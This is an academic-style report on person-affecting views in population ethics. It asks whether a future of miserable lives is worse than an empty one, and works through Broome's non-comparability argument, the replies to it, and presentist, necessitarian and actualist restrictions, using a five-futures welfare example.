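# Person-affecting population ethics and permanently bad futures

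## What person-affecting views claim and how futures are compared

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy about choices that affect who will exist, how many people will exist and how well their lives will go. *Population axiology*, a survey by Greaves, lists examples such as having another child, funding condom distribution and preventing climate change from reducing how many people the Earth can sustain. When a choice doesn't affect who exists, moral theories can simply compare how the same people fare under each option, but in population ethics some people exist in only one of the outcomes.

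Person-affecting views start from the thought that morality concerns what happens to people, so nothing can be bad unless it is bad for someone. This is easy to accept when the same people exist in both outcomes, but harder to apply when they don't. Suppose that after everyone now alive has died, either nobody follows or a large population follows whose lives consist mostly of suffering. Nearly everyone would say that the future full of suffering is worse. But the sufferers would never have existed in the empty future, so it is unclear for whom that future would have been better. Parfit's unfinished essay *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017) gives a simpler version of the puzzle, in which either Sam exists and has fifty years of suffering, or Sam never exists.

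### Welfare levels and the total view

To compare futures, philosophers usually assign each person a welfare level, a number that represents how good or bad that person's whole life is for them. Good lives get positive numbers, bad lives get negative numbers, and neutral lives, which are neither good nor bad for the people who live them, get zero. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), in *Population Ethics*, point out that a life can be neutral either because it contains nothing good or bad or because the good and bad in it balance exactly.

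A miserable life is a life below the neutral level. Many writers call it a life worse than nonexistence, but calling it that assumes an answer to the puzzle about Sam. A life can contain suffering without being miserable. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer (2024) imagines Amy and Zara, who would each have six months of suffering. Amy would also have sixty years of happiness, while Zara would have only one month. Amy's life is well above the neutral level and Zara's is below it.

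The numbers show which lives are better or worse, and Greaves explains that the sizes of the differences are usually assumed to be meaningful too, so moving from 50 to 51 is a tenth of the improvement of moving from 50 to 60. Nobody can measure lives this finely, but the simplification makes the structure of a moral view easier to see. Writers who use these numbers normally stipulate that the outcomes do not differ in other ways that might matter, such as whether people get what they deserve.

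On the total view, one outcome is better than another exactly when it contains more welfare in sum. For an outcome X with n people at welfare levels w₁ to wₙ, the value is

V(X) = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ,

or equivalently the number of people times their average welfare. It makes no difference to this sum whether the welfare goes to people who exist already or to new ones. Raising an existing person from 1 to 100 adds 99 to the total, and creating a new person at 100 adds 100. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill draw the consequence that on the total view the second is slightly better.

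### Better outcomes and permissible acts

The total view is an axiological claim, meaning a claim about which outcomes are better. Deontic claims are about which acts are permissible, required or wrong. An act is permissible if it is not wrong, and required if it would be wrong not to do it.

Someone can believe that an outcome would be better without believing that anyone must bring it about. In one of Parfit's cases, a fairly small gift to an aid agency would save a distant child's life. Most people think that things would go better if they gave the money, but that they do nothing wrong if they keep it. Similarly, someone could hold that a world with more happy people is better and still deny that anyone has to create them. Total utilitarianism links the two kinds of claim by adding to the total view the deontic claim that we must always do whatever maximises total welfare.

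At the other extreme, Pummer denies that the goodness of outcomes generates any requirement at all. Suppose someone could make the world better by beaming happy people into existence on a distant uninhabited planet. On Pummer's view, the fact that this would make the world better would not require them to do it. We must save a drowning child because of the reasons, from the child's point of view, against letting the child die. Greaves, by contrast, holds that every plausible moral theory includes some ranking of outcomes, since even a theory that strictly limits promoting the good must leave some room for promoting it. This disagreement matters in practice for comparing terrible futures. A purely deontic view can forbid people to bring about such a future, but it offers no comparison between two terrible futures when nobody has a choice between them.

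### Narveson's slogan and Parfit's principle

The modern discussion goes back to Jan Narveson's *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967). Narveson was answering the common objection that utilitarianism obliges us to have as many children as possible so long as their happiness would exceed their misery. He replied that every utilitarian duty arises on somebody's account. The classical utilitarians wanted everyone to be as happy as possible, and he read this to mean that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible, which does not require us to create more people.

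Narveson illustrated the point with an imaginary country, Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to rise. It will rise because a city of extremely happy Martians is to become part of the country. The average goes up, but no existing Fervian is any happier, and Narveson thought the Fervians would be right to feel cheated. A happy child raises the average in the same way. Other people may have reasons to want the child, who might delight the parents or bring peace to the world, but Narveson set these indirect effects aside and thought that the child's own happiness was not a reason to have the child. When the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart confessed that he preferred a universe of two million happy beings to one with a million equally happy beings, Narveson attributed the preference to taste.

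In 1973 Narveson condensed this into a slogan: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Broome (2005), who shares the thought, named it the intuition of neutrality. The slogan is only about happy people. Narveson also believed that we have a duty not to have a child who would be miserable. The view that we have this duty but no duty to have happy children is now known as the Asymmetry.

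Parfit stated the person-affecting idea as two principles, one axiological (or "telic," in his terms) and one deontic. On the Narrow Telic Principle, an outcome cannot be worse than another if it is worse for no one. On the Narrow Deontic Principle, an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for no one. To show how much they imply, he imagined that people discover a way to live for a thousand years that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they die. Since the absence of later generations is worse for no one, the principles imply that this ending is no worse than the alternative and that nobody acted wrongly. Parfit thought both principles were deeply mistaken, though not obviously so, because it is natural to doubt that anything could be bad if it would be bad for no one.

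Much depends on the meaning of "worse for". When the same people exist in both outcomes, an outcome is worse for someone if their welfare is lower in it. When a person exists in only one outcome, there is no second welfare level to compare, and small differences in wording start to matter. Pummer describes a strong axiological view on which one outcome is better than another only if it is better for at least one particular person. In a fixed population, this requirement is equivalent to Parfit's telic principle. The two can differ if the sufferers exist only in the worse outcome. One might then argue that this outcome is worse for them, even though the better outcome is not better for anyone who exists in it.

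### Differing definitions

Authors disagree about what makes a view person-affecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* starts from a deliberately cautious formulation: a choice is wrong, and makes the resulting future worse than another, only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist in that future, whether by harming them, making things worse for them or in some other way. This is a necessary condition, so it leaves open when a choice that is bad for someone is wrong.

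Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, instead sharpens the second half of Narveson's slogan. He defines person-affecting views as those implying that, other things equal, we are permitted but not required to create people who would have good lives. This definition makes the class easy to identify, but it doesn't cover miserable lives or explain why creating happy people is optional. Thornley defines the views differently in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, as those on which the moral importance of a person's welfare depends on that person's temporal or modal status, meaning when they exist, or whether they are actual or merely possible.

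Pummer defines person-affecting views as holding that moral reasons for or against an act depend wholly on what particular individuals could say for or against it from their own self-interested points of view. This definition covers suffering as directly as happiness. Pummer uses it to derive the freedom not to create happy people, because someone who never exists has no point of view from which to object.

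In this report, a person-affecting view is one on which the goodness of outcomes, or the rightness of acts, depends on how they affect particular people, and on which there is no requirement to create people merely because they would be happy. The first condition alone would also admit views like Parfit's preferred Wide Principle, which appeals to what is good for people. That principle treats a happy existence as a benefit to the person who gets it, and counts an outcome as in one way worse if it benefits people less. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill observe that a view which counts such benefits could easily coincide with the total view. The second condition includes "merely" because a person-affecting view can require people to have children for the sake of those who already exist. Pummer, for example, accepts that there is moral pressure to avoid extinction and denies only that the happiness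 of possible future people is a source of it.

### Five futures

We can compare the views with a single example. Suppose 100 people exist now and their choice will determine which of five futures comes about.

| Future | The 100 existing people | New people | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 50 each | none | 5,000 |
| Good | 50 each | 1,000 at 80 | 85,000 |
| Mediocre | 51 each | 1,000 others at 5 | 10,100 |
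| Miserable | 51 each | 1,000 others at −50 | −44,900 |
| Worse Miserable | 51 each | 1,000 others again at −90 | −84,900 |

We assume that no new person appears in more than one future. This is realistic for large choices, because they change when children are conceived and therefore which children come into existence. The assumption leads to the non-identity problem, which is the difficulty of explaining what is wrong with a choice that leaves later people badly off when they would not have existed without it.

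The total view ranks the five futures in the order Good, Mediocre, Empty, Miserable, Worse Miserable. The extra point for each existing person in the last three rows of the table hardly affects this ranking, because it adds only 100 to the total, which 1,000 new lives at an average of −0.1 would cancel. The size of the new population matters far more. If Mediocre had 16,000 new people at level 5 instead of 1,000, its total would be 85,100, and the total view would place it above Good. The same arithmetic leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population with excellent lives, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. Many philosophers look for an alternative to the total view for this reason.

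The ranking also depends on where zero lies. Suppose lives we scored at 10 are really neutral. Every welfare level then falls by 10, which gives Empty a corrected total of 4,000 and Mediocre a total of −900, so the two change places. Good stays above Mediocre wherever zero lies, because the two futures contain the same number of people and the correction changes both totals by the same amount. A mistake about the neutral level can therefore change any comparison with Empty, but not the total view's ranking of the four populated futures among themselves.

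Comparing Empty with any of the other futures is what Parfit called a Different Number Case, the kind he thought raises the hardest questions. Empty and Good differ only in that Good adds 1,000 happy lives. The comparison between Empty and Miserable is a numerical version of the question about a future full of suffering, except that the existing people do slightly better if the suffering comes. Miserable and Worse Miserable contain the same number of people, but the victims are different, so none of the victims in Worse Miserable would have had the milder misery instead. The existing people have a welfare level of 51 in Miserable, Worse Miserable and Mediocre, so their own welfare gives them no reason to prefer any of the three to the others.

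## Whether a life can be worse than never existing

In Miserable, each of the 1,000 new people has a welfare level of −50, and in Empty none of them exists. If an argument of Broome's works, existing cannot be better or worse for anyone than never existing. In that case, we cannot give the natural explanation of why Empty is better, which is that existing is worse for these people than never existing.

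### The argument against comparing

Broome made the argument about happy lives. If it were better for a woman to live than never to have lived, then never living would have been worse for her. But then there would have been no "her" for it to be worse for. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) point out in *The value of existence* that the same reasoning works against the claim that existing can be worse for someone. It applies to Parfit's Sam, who will either suffer for fifty years or never exist. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2015) separate the premises in *On the social and personal value of existence*. The names used below for the premises come from Bykvist, who accepts all of the premises.

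1. Converse: if existing is worse for Sam than never existing, then never existing is better for Sam than existing.
2. Accessibility: if never existing is better for Sam than existing, then it would still be better for him if he never existed.
3. Actualism: if Sam never existed, nothing would be better or worse for him than anything else.

Suppose that existing is worse for Sam than never existing. Then never existing is better for him, by Converse, and it would be better for him even if he never existed, by Accessibility. Actualism rules out this last claim, so existing is not worse for Sam than never existing.

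Converse is hard to deny, since "worse" is just the reverse of "better". Accessibility is true in ordinary cases. If a job in Paris would be better for Maria than a job in London, the Paris job would still be better for her if she took the London one. *The Benefits of Coming into Existence* (Bykvist 2007) makes the general assumption that nobody can have a property or stand in a relation in a possible world where they don't exist, and Actualism follows from this.

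Narveson had already made a similar point about happiness in 1967. To say whether a child is happier as a result of being born, we need something to compare the child's happiness with, and there seems to be no sensible candidate. The argument is more troubling when applied to misery, because it casts doubt on the claim that a life can be worse for someone than never existing. *Can it ever be better never to have existed at all?* (Roberts 2003) recognizes this problem and treats that claim as critical to whether consequentialists should add up welfare in the traditional way or adopt a person-affecting theory.

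### Denying Accessibility

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reject Accessibility. They treat "better for" as a relation between two states of affairs and a person. States of affairs are abstract, so the state of Sam's never existing exists whether or not it obtains. Sam is concrete and exists only if he lives. If he lives, all three exist, and never existing can be better for him than his life. If he never lives, the relation doesn't hold, because there is no Sam. So we can say that Sam's life is worse for him than never existing without having to say that he would have been better off if he had never existed.

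This removes an obstacle to the comparison, but we still need a reason to think it is true. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz ask us to imagine Sam's guardian angel, who cares only about Sam. When the angel compares two lives that Sam might have, she prefers the one with higher welfare. When she compares a life of negative welfare with no life at all, she prefers no life. She can form this preference for Sam's sake without assigning a welfare level to nonexistence. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also suggest a more ambitious definition, on which one outcome is better for a person than another exactly when we ought to prefer it for that person's sake. They admit that this would be circular if "for that person's sake" just meant "caring only about what is better for that person".

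Bykvist thinks that claims about what is better for someone must reduce to comparisons between that person's levels of wellbeing. Anyone who agrees with him will say that the angel's preference is not about what is better for Sam. The angel example does show that we understand what it means to decide against having a child for the child's own sake, as a couple might if they knew that any child of theirs would have a short and agonising life. But a defender of noncomparative harm (discussed below) can accept that too.

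Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve raise a different difficulty. Suppose we are deciding whether to create a person whose life would be awful. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz want to say that, while the decision is open, never existing would be better for this person. But their view implies that once we have irrevocably decided against creating the person, never existing is no longer better for them, since there is nobody for it to be better for. It is strange that a comparison that guided our decision should stop being true because we acted on it. *Comparing Existence and Non-Existence* (2022) identifies the same commitment: anyone who gives up Accessibility must hold that whether one possible world is better for a person than another can depend on which world is actual.

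I think the practical version of this objection can be answered, although the theoretical oddity remains. The person deciding can rely on the fact that if the child were created, existing would be worse for the child than never existing. That conditional is true both before and after the decision, and it is enough to explain why the child should not be created.

### Letting the nonexistent be worse off

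Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve keep Accessibility and weaken Actualism. They agree that people who never exist have no level of wellbeing, but hold that such people still have some properties. Suppose Nelson had survived Trafalgar and had a son with Emma Hamilton, and that this son would have had a great life. We can describe the son in enough detail to identify him and talk about how his life would have gone, so he has at least the property of having a great life in that counterfactual situation. They think it is no more mysterious to say that never being born is worse for this son than to say that it is worse for the Pope not to have married. For something to be better or worse for a person, their revised premise requires only that the person exist in at least one of the outcomes under consideration.

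On this view, it is better for Sam never to exist, and this is true whichever outcome comes about. But the view relies on an unusual account of persons, on which a person in ordinary conversation is a set of possible descriptions that share an identity across different situations. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz object that such sets are abstract objects, which have no bodies, make no decisions and can't be happy or sad, so they can't be persons. Ingmar Persson also holds that never existing can be worse for merely possible beings. *Persson's merely possible persons* replies that his argument is invalid as stated, and that the premises needed to repair it are highly problematic.

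Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve themselves also describe an ethical problem with treating existence as a benefit. Suppose exactly one of two possible people, Fiona and Georgina, will come into existence, and we can set each one's chance. Fiona's life would be worth 70 and Georgina's 69. If existence is a benefit, and if fairness applies to it as it does to medical treatment for existing people, we should give each of them an equal chance. But hardly anyone thinks it would be unfair to Georgina to make sure that Fiona exists instead. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that benefits we give people by creating them may not have the same moral force as benefits to people who exist anyway, though they don't explain why.

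### Counting nonexistence as zero

A simpler way to make the comparison is to assign nonexistence a welfare level of zero. If Sam's welfare would be −50 if he existed, then existing is 50 points worse for him than never existing. Roberts defends this approach for an imagined woman, Nora, whose life is miserable. Where Nora doesn't exist, she has no properties, and Roberts argues that this empty set adds up to zero wellbeing. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think this is contradictory, because having zero wellbeing is itself a property.

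Holtug (2001), in *On the value of coming into existence*, also argues that existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve count him among those who reject Accessibility, but he also has an argument, which Bykvist quotes, that we may assign zero value to never existing. He reasons that a life in which nothing good or bad ever happens to a person has zero value for that person, and nothing good or bad happens to someone who never exists either.

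Broome replied that having no value is different from having zero value. Logic, for example, has no temperature, but that doesn't make it colder than the ocean. Holtug answered that zero temperature requires certain properties to be present, whereas zero value requires only that certain properties be absent. Bykvist sides with Broome and thinks the more important problem is that, without a person, there is nobody for nonexistence to be neutral for. A life with nothing good or bad in it, by contrast, is neutral for the person who lives it.

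Bykvist shows that far too many things would be neutral for Sam if "neutral for Sam" only meant "neither good nor bad for Sam", which doesn't require Sam to exist. The number 6 would be neutral for him, because it can't be good or bad for him. In a world where he doesn't exist, even states in which he suffers horribly would be neutral for him. This definition would also create a bizarre problem for egalitarians. If everyone who might have existed but doesn't has a welfare level of zero, the only way to make everyone equal is to bring every existing person down to zero as well.

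Holtug could make the weaker claim that nonexistence is neutral for Sam only if Sam exists. A theory on which people's attitudes determine what is good, bad or neutral for them might support this, since an existing person can be indifferent to never having lived. But on that theory, never having lived could also be good for someone who wished for it. Bykvist thinks this is impossible, because a benefit must be something the person could enjoy, and nobody could be around to enjoy never existing.

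On the total view, leaving someone out of the sum gives the same result as including them at zero, but on any view that uses averages or inequality, an extra person at zero changes the result. So being able to write a zero in the column for Empty doesn't show that the 1,000 people have a welfare level there.

### Bad for someone without being worse

Many philosophers accept Broome's argument but deny that it makes creating Sam innocent. Bykvist distinguishes absolute harms, which put a person in a state that is bad for them, from comparative harms, which put a person in a state that is worse for them than some alternative. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. Someone moderately rich who loses some money suffers a comparative harm but may still be doing well. If I must cause you severe pain and I cause as little as I can, I harm you absolutely, though no alternative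 would have been better for you. On this view, creating Sam harms him absolutely, and Broome's argument against comparing existence with nonexistence does not affect that claim.

In *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, McMahan (2013) calls the benefits and harms we give people by causing them to exist existential benefits and harms. Causing someone to exist is good for that person when the good elements of the life outweigh the bad ones, and bad for that person when they don't. Most existential benefits and harms are noncomparative. An exception is when we could cause the same person to exist with either sixty or eighty good years. Both options would give an existential benefit, and the longer life would also be better for that person. Whether a benefit is existential can also depend on which act we have in mind. A friend's present is an ordinary benefit relative to the friend's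 act of giving it, but it may be an existential benefit relative to the acts that led to your conception.

Parfit defends the same idea by comparing two ways of causing Sam to suffer. If Sam already exists and we make his life full of suffering, we clearly harm him. Parfit thinks it would be no less bad for Sam if we gave him the same life by causing him to exist. He compares this with killing, which can harm someone because the rest of their life would have been good, even though they have stopped existing and so are not badly off. So an act can harm someone without leaving them in a worse state than they would otherwise have been in. Parfit therefore says that it would be worse if Sam existed because Sam's life would be bad for him, while never existing would not have been bad for him.

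This gives the intuitive answer about Sam without any peculiar claims about people who don't exist. But it creates two problems for person-affecting views. First, their defenders can no longer say that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. They have to accept that it can also be worse because it is bad for someone. The second problem concerns happy lives. Parfit argues that if being caused to exist can be bad for people even though never existing would not have been better for them, it can also be good for people in the same way. He allows that our reasons not to harm may be stronger than our reasons to benefit, but thinks this is only a difference of degree. McMahan goes further and argues that we have a moral reason to benefit people by causing them to exist. Bykvist is more cautious and leaves open how much weight the harms and benefits of being created have compared with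 those to existing people.

### A comparison that works in one direction

In *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, Nebel (2019) finds it unsatisfying to say either that existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing, or that it cannot. If existing could be better for a happy person, we would seem to have a reason to create happy people, which many deny. If existing could not be worse for a person whose life is nothing but suffering, it would be hard to explain why creating this person wrongs them. Nebel explores a view he calls asymmetric comparativism, which holds that a bad life is worse for a person than never existing, but a good life is not better, worse, or equally good.

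Nebel's explanation starts from conditional desires. Suppose I want to scratch my nose if it itches. The worst result is an itch I can't scratch. I should prefer having no itch to that, but I needn't prefer an itch I can scratch to no itch. Some things may be good for people in the same conditional way. If so, getting them is better than needing them and going without, but no better than never needing them. The same reasoning would make a life of frustrated needs worse than no life, without making a life of satisfied needs better than no life.

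Nebel doesn't answer Broome's argument in this explanation. He sets it aside, and says that if it is sound then asymmetric comparativism is false along with the symmetric kind. So someone who wants Nebel's view still has to give up Accessibility or Actualism. The view does show that these metaphysical replies are compatible with different attitudes to happy lives. (Benatar's antinatalism also starts from an asymmetry, which Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, accepts while denying that it supports the conclusion that it is better never to have been.)

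### The result for Empty and Miserable

We can now see exactly what goes wrong when a person-affecting view accepts that existence and nonexistence are incomparable. Suppose that

(a) one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone, and

(b) no outcome is better or worse for someone who exists in only one of the two.

The 100 existing people have a welfare level of 50 in Empty and 51 in Miserable, so Empty is not better for any of them. The other 1,000 people exist only in Miserable, so by (b) Empty is not better for any of them either. Empty is therefore better for nobody, so by (a) it is not better than Miserable.

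The derivation works however bad the new lives are and however many there are, so we could replace the 1,000 people at −50 with a billion people at −1,000. If we also assume that an outcome is better whenever it is better for some people and worse for none, Miserable is actually better than Empty, because the existing people gain a point each. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz use a related case to show how implausible (a) and (b) are together. In their case, the future contains either excellent lives or an equal number of hellish lives lived by different people, and people who exist now fare equally well either way. Together, (a) and (b) imply that the excellent future is not better than the hellish one.

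Each position escapes the result, or accepts it, in its own way.

| Position | What it gives up | Is Miserable worse for the 1,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhenius and Rabinowicz; Holtug | Accessibility | Yes, if they exist |
| Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve | Part of Actualism | Yes, whether or not they exist |
| Roberts | Actualism | Yes, by 50 points each |
| Parfit; McMahan | Assumption (a) | No, but it is bad for them |
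| Heyd | The claim that Empty is better | No |

David Heyd, whom Arrhenius and Rabinowicz quote, accepts both assumptions and holds that a person-affecting theory can't treat existing as worse than not existing. Bader, in *The asymmetry*, agrees that existing and not existing can't be compared, and thinks two populations are comparable only if they are the same size. On that view, Miserable isn't better than Empty either, despite the extra point for each existing person, because the two futures can't be ranked.

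Besides rejecting (b), Arrhenius and Rabinowicz need to weaken (a). Suppose Empty is the actual future. Then the 1,000 sufferers never exist, and on their view nothing is better for people who never exist. Empty is therefore better for nobody, so (a) still implies that it isn't better than Miserable. They replace (a) with a weaker principle that they credit to Holtug, on which an outcome can be better than another if it would be better for someone who would exist in at least one of the two outcomes. If Miserable came about, the 1,000 sufferers would exist, and Empty would be better for them. The weaker principle therefore allows us to say that Empty is better, whichever of the two is actual.

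It allows this but doesn't require it, because it states only a necessary condition. In our example, the 100 existing people would each lose a point in Empty, which counts against choosing it. Hardly anyone would think that a total of 100 points for people who are already doing well could justify a total of −50,000 for people in misery, but that judgement needs a further principle about how to weigh one person's welfare against another's.

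Allowing comparisons between existence and nonexistence also has consequences for happy lives. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz consider a principle on which an outcome is better if it would be better for everyone who would exist in either outcome. One change to a small population of people with excellent lives would make each of them slightly better off and add many people whose lives are barely worth living. If a life barely worth living is better for someone than no life, this change is better for everyone. A second change would share the welfare equally, so that everyone has a life barely worth living. If equality has some value, we can choose the numbers so that the result is at least as good. The large population with lives barely worth living is then better than the original small one, which is the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who accepts comparisons in order to condemn Miserable has to reject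 one of the other steps or accept this conclusion as well. On Nebel's asymmetric comparativism, the first change is not better for everyone, because the added lives would not be better for the people who live them.

### Starting a life and continuing one

A life not worth starting is easy to confuse with a life not worth continuing. When we ask whether someone's life is worth continuing, we compare a shorter and a longer life for the same person. The person exists in both outcomes, so Broome's argument doesn't apply. Broome thinks this is the only comparison people can properly be making when they talk about a life worth living, and that "a life worth continuing" would be a better name.

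A life worth continuing may not have been worth starting, and vice versa. Suppose for simplicity that the welfare of a life is the sum of the welfare in each year. A woman has accumulated 80 points by the age of seventy and faces five more years at −2 each. Continuing is worse for her than dying now, but her life as a whole will be well above the neutral level either way. A man has accumulated −60 points by the age of forty and can expect another twenty years at 1 point each. It is better for him to go on living, but his life as a whole will still be well below the neutral level. So we can't tell whether someone's life was worth starting from whether they want to go on living.

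The Center for Reducing Suffering suggests that we can't even say which lives are worth living unless we compare them with not living at all. Bader shows how to avoid this by comparing only different lengths of life. Let V(t) be the value of a life up to time t. Consider lives in which, for every time t, there is an earlier time t′ such that

V(t′) > V(t).

Whenever a life like this ends, it would have been better if it had ended sooner. Bader counts a life as worth not living if it is exactly as good as some life of this kind. That includes the life of the man above. His life doesn't get steadily worse, because its last twenty years are an improvement, but it is exactly as good as one that declines steadily to −40.

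Bader then imagines adding a steadily worsening life to a population and repeatedly halving that life's length. Each cut makes the enlarged population better. The length approaches zero, so the limit of the sequence is the original population. Bader doesn't infer that the original population is better, because on his view it can't be compared with any population in the sequence. But he uses the sequence to explain the Asymmetry at the level of reasons. Nebel finds it at least somewhat strange to accept that it is better for a person who would be miserable to live as little of that life as possible, but deny that it would be better for this person not to live it at all.

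### A court and a hospital

Courts have had to compare life with never existing in wrongful-life cases, in which a disabled child sues because someone's negligence led to their birth. In *Becker v Schwartz* (1978), a couple had a child with Down's syndrome when the mother was thirty-seven. They claimed that her doctors never told them that the risk rises with age or that a test was available, and that they would have ended the pregnancy if they had known. The doctors had not caused the condition, so the child could have avoided it only by not being born.

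New York's highest court dismissed the child's claim. Damages for negligence are supposed to put the injured person in the position they would have been in without the negligence, and the court held that the law could not compare an impaired life with nonexistence. It left the question of whether it is better never to have been born to philosophers and theologians. But it allowed the parents to claim the cost of caring for the child. The parents existed in both outcomes, so the court could compare their finances in each.

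The decision fits Broome's argument well, but it gives little support to the claim that no life can be worse than nonexistence. Many people with Down's syndrome have good lives, so the child's claim would probably have failed even if the court had been willing to compare her life with nonexistence. An absolute notion of harm wouldn't have helped the child much either. It would let a court say that a truly miserable life harms the person who lives it, but calculating damages in the usual way would still require that comparison.

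Medical researchers have asked the easier question of whether some states are worse than death. Rubin and colleagues studied hospital patients who rated some states this way. Such ratings are about continuing a life rather than starting one.

A patient who would rather die than go on in such a state may have had seventy good years, and is comparing a longer version of the same life with a shorter one. So the ratings are evidence that some people believe they would be better off dying than living in certain states, but we can't infer from them how many lives, taken as a whole, fall below the neutral level.

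People's judgements about whether their lives are worthwhile may also reflect more than their welfare. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve describe a man whose life consists mostly of struggle and suffering, but who has treated others well and pursued noble aims. If a neighbour tells him that his life isn't worth living, he can reasonably feel insulted, even if he agrees that his welfare is very low. He may value his existence for reasons that have little to do with how good his life has been for him. So we can't tell whether the people in Miserable are at −50 just by asking them if they are glad to exist.

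## Whose interests count

Even if existing is worse for the 1,000 people in Miserable than never existing, it doesn't follow that we should prefer Empty, because their welfare might not count. Thornley explains that person-affecting views typically class some people as "extra", and that on these views the welfare of extra people doesn't matter in the way that everyone else's does. Whether Empty is better than Miserable on such a view therefore depends on who is extra.

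### People who are alive now or will exist anyway

Presentism counts only people who are alive when we choose. Necessitarianism counts everyone who will exist whatever we choose, which includes some people who haven't been born yet. In the choice between Empty and Miserable, the two views count the same 100 people. Those people have a total welfare of 5,000 in Empty and 5,100 in Miserable, so both views favour Miserable.

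Both views also favour Miserable over Good, in which 1,000 different people would have excellent lives, because the existing people are again one point better off in Miserable. Arrhenius (2003), in *The Person-Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People*, describes a realistic case with this structure. A country can adopt an energy policy that slightly benefits its present citizens but produces waste that will make future people miserable. Without the policy, different people would exist and have very good lives. Arrhenius uses the case against strict comparativism, which ignores anyone who exists in only one of the two outcomes compared. With only two options, strict comparativism ignores the same people as necessitarianism, and it favours the energy policy.

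Thornley gives an example even closer to the choice between Empty and Miserable. Nikita makes people who aren't extra slightly worse off to prevent the creation of a huge number of extra people with awful lives. Her act seems right, but if extra people don't matter at all, it is wrong, since it makes things worse for the only people who count.

Presentism's appeal is easier to see when the extra people would be happy. Thornley imagines that our generation could slightly raise the probability of a future with 10¹⁷ wonderful lives, but only by making our own lives barely worth living. If we had to maximise expected total welfare, an increase in probability of less than one in a million would be enough to require this sacrifice. Many people think those already alive have a claim on us that possible people lack. But refusing to ruin our own lives to create happy strangers is very different from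 creating miserable ones to gain a point each.

Presentism also has odd results for future people whom hardly anyone would want to ignore. tlevin (2022), in *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter*, imagines someone who spends a year writing a better kindergarten curriculum. It reaches classrooms six years later, when most of the children are five and so weren't yet born when it was written. On presentism, helping these children had no moral value, though a second-grade curriculum might have had some, because some of its students would already have been alive. In another of tlevin's cases, a hiker leaves broken glass on a path and ten years later sees a child cut herself on it. The child is eight, so on presentism the risk of injuring her gave the hiker no reason to pick up the glass when it was left.

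The cut hurts an eight-year-old as much as it would hurt an eleven-year-old, and the child's date of birth doesn't excuse the hiker. Likewise, if Miserable comes about, its 1,000 people will be as real as we are and will feel their misery as we would feel ours. A presentist would also have to change their judgment once these people were born. Before their birth, presentism implies that sparing all of them isn't worth 100 points. Afterwards, it gives their suffering full weight and could require the original 100 people to give up far more than 100 points to relieve it.

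Necessitarianism avoids the hiker's excuse if the child would have existed anyway. Noah Scales defends a restriction of this kind in a comment on tlevin's post. He thinks the curriculum and the clean path matter because we can expect somebody to exist who will benefit from them. But when a person's existence is up to us, he thinks it makes no sense to give that person moral status before conception. Otherwise, he asks, should he feel guilty about all the children he could have conceived and didn't?

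That is a good question for someone who believes in a duty to have children, but it doesn't show that we can ignore the people we do create. If we choose Empty, nobody can complain that we failed to create them, but if we choose Miserable, 1,000 people can complain about what we did. The fact that they exist only because of our choice hardly makes us less responsible for their misery.

Necessitarianism also protects fewer future people than it may seem to. Large choices change which children are conceived, so as time goes on, fewer of the people born will be people who would have existed whatever we chose. Necessitarians may count nobody in the distant future, and presentists certainly count nobody that far ahead.

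One possible repair is to ignore extra people with good lives but count extra people with bad ones. Thornley calls this an asymmetric view. An asymmetric necessitarian scores Empty at 5,000 and Miserable at 5,100 − 50,000 = −44,900, and so prefers Empty. This is the right answer, but the repair undermines the original reason for the restriction. If the happy people don't count because their existence depends on our choice, it is hard to see why the miserable people do, since their existence depends on it too.

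Another repair is soft comparativism, which counts everyone's welfare but gives more weight to people who exist in both outcomes (Arrhenius 2009, *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?*). Suppose each point for these people counts k times as much as a point for anyone else. Miserable is then better than Empty only if 100k > 50,000, that is, if k is greater than 500. Any sensible k is lower than that, so Empty is better. But soft comparativism also gives some weight to happy lives. Existing people are no worse off in Good than in Empty, and Good adds 1,000 people at 80, so Good is better. If we have to bring about the better outcome, we have to create these people, which person-affecting views deny.

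### Actual people

Actualism counts everyone who exists or will exist in the actual world, and ignores people who are merely possible. Quine held a view of this kind. According to Gustafsson (2024), in *The Need for Merely Possible People*, Quine needed it to avoid recognising possible things that aren't actual. The restriction is more appealing than one based on dates of birth. The child who cuts herself on the glass is actual, so she counts, and she would count even if the hiker's choices had somehow led to her conception. It can seem strange to worry about someone who never exists, since they never feel anything.

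The problem for actualism is that who actually exists depends on what we choose. Caspar Hare distinguished two versions of actualism in 2007, and Spencer's *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission* quotes his definitions. On strong actualism, we evaluate every option by how it affects the people who actually exist, given the choice we in fact make. On weak actualism, we evaluate each option by how it affects the people who would exist if we chose it.

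Under strong actualism, therefore, the comparison between Empty and Miserable depends on which one we choose. The table gives the total welfare of the people who count, with nonexistence entered as zero.

| If we choose | People who count | Their total in Empty | Their total in Miserable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | The 100 existing people | 5,000 | 5,100 |
| Miserable | All 1,100 people | 5,000 | −44,900 |

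If we choose Empty, the 1,000 sufferers are merely possible, and Miserable would have been better for everyone who counts, so we ought to have chosen Miserable. If we choose Miserable, the sufferers are actual, and we ought to have chosen Empty. Spencer calls this a weak dilemma, a situation in which one option is permissible, but it is always the one we don't choose.

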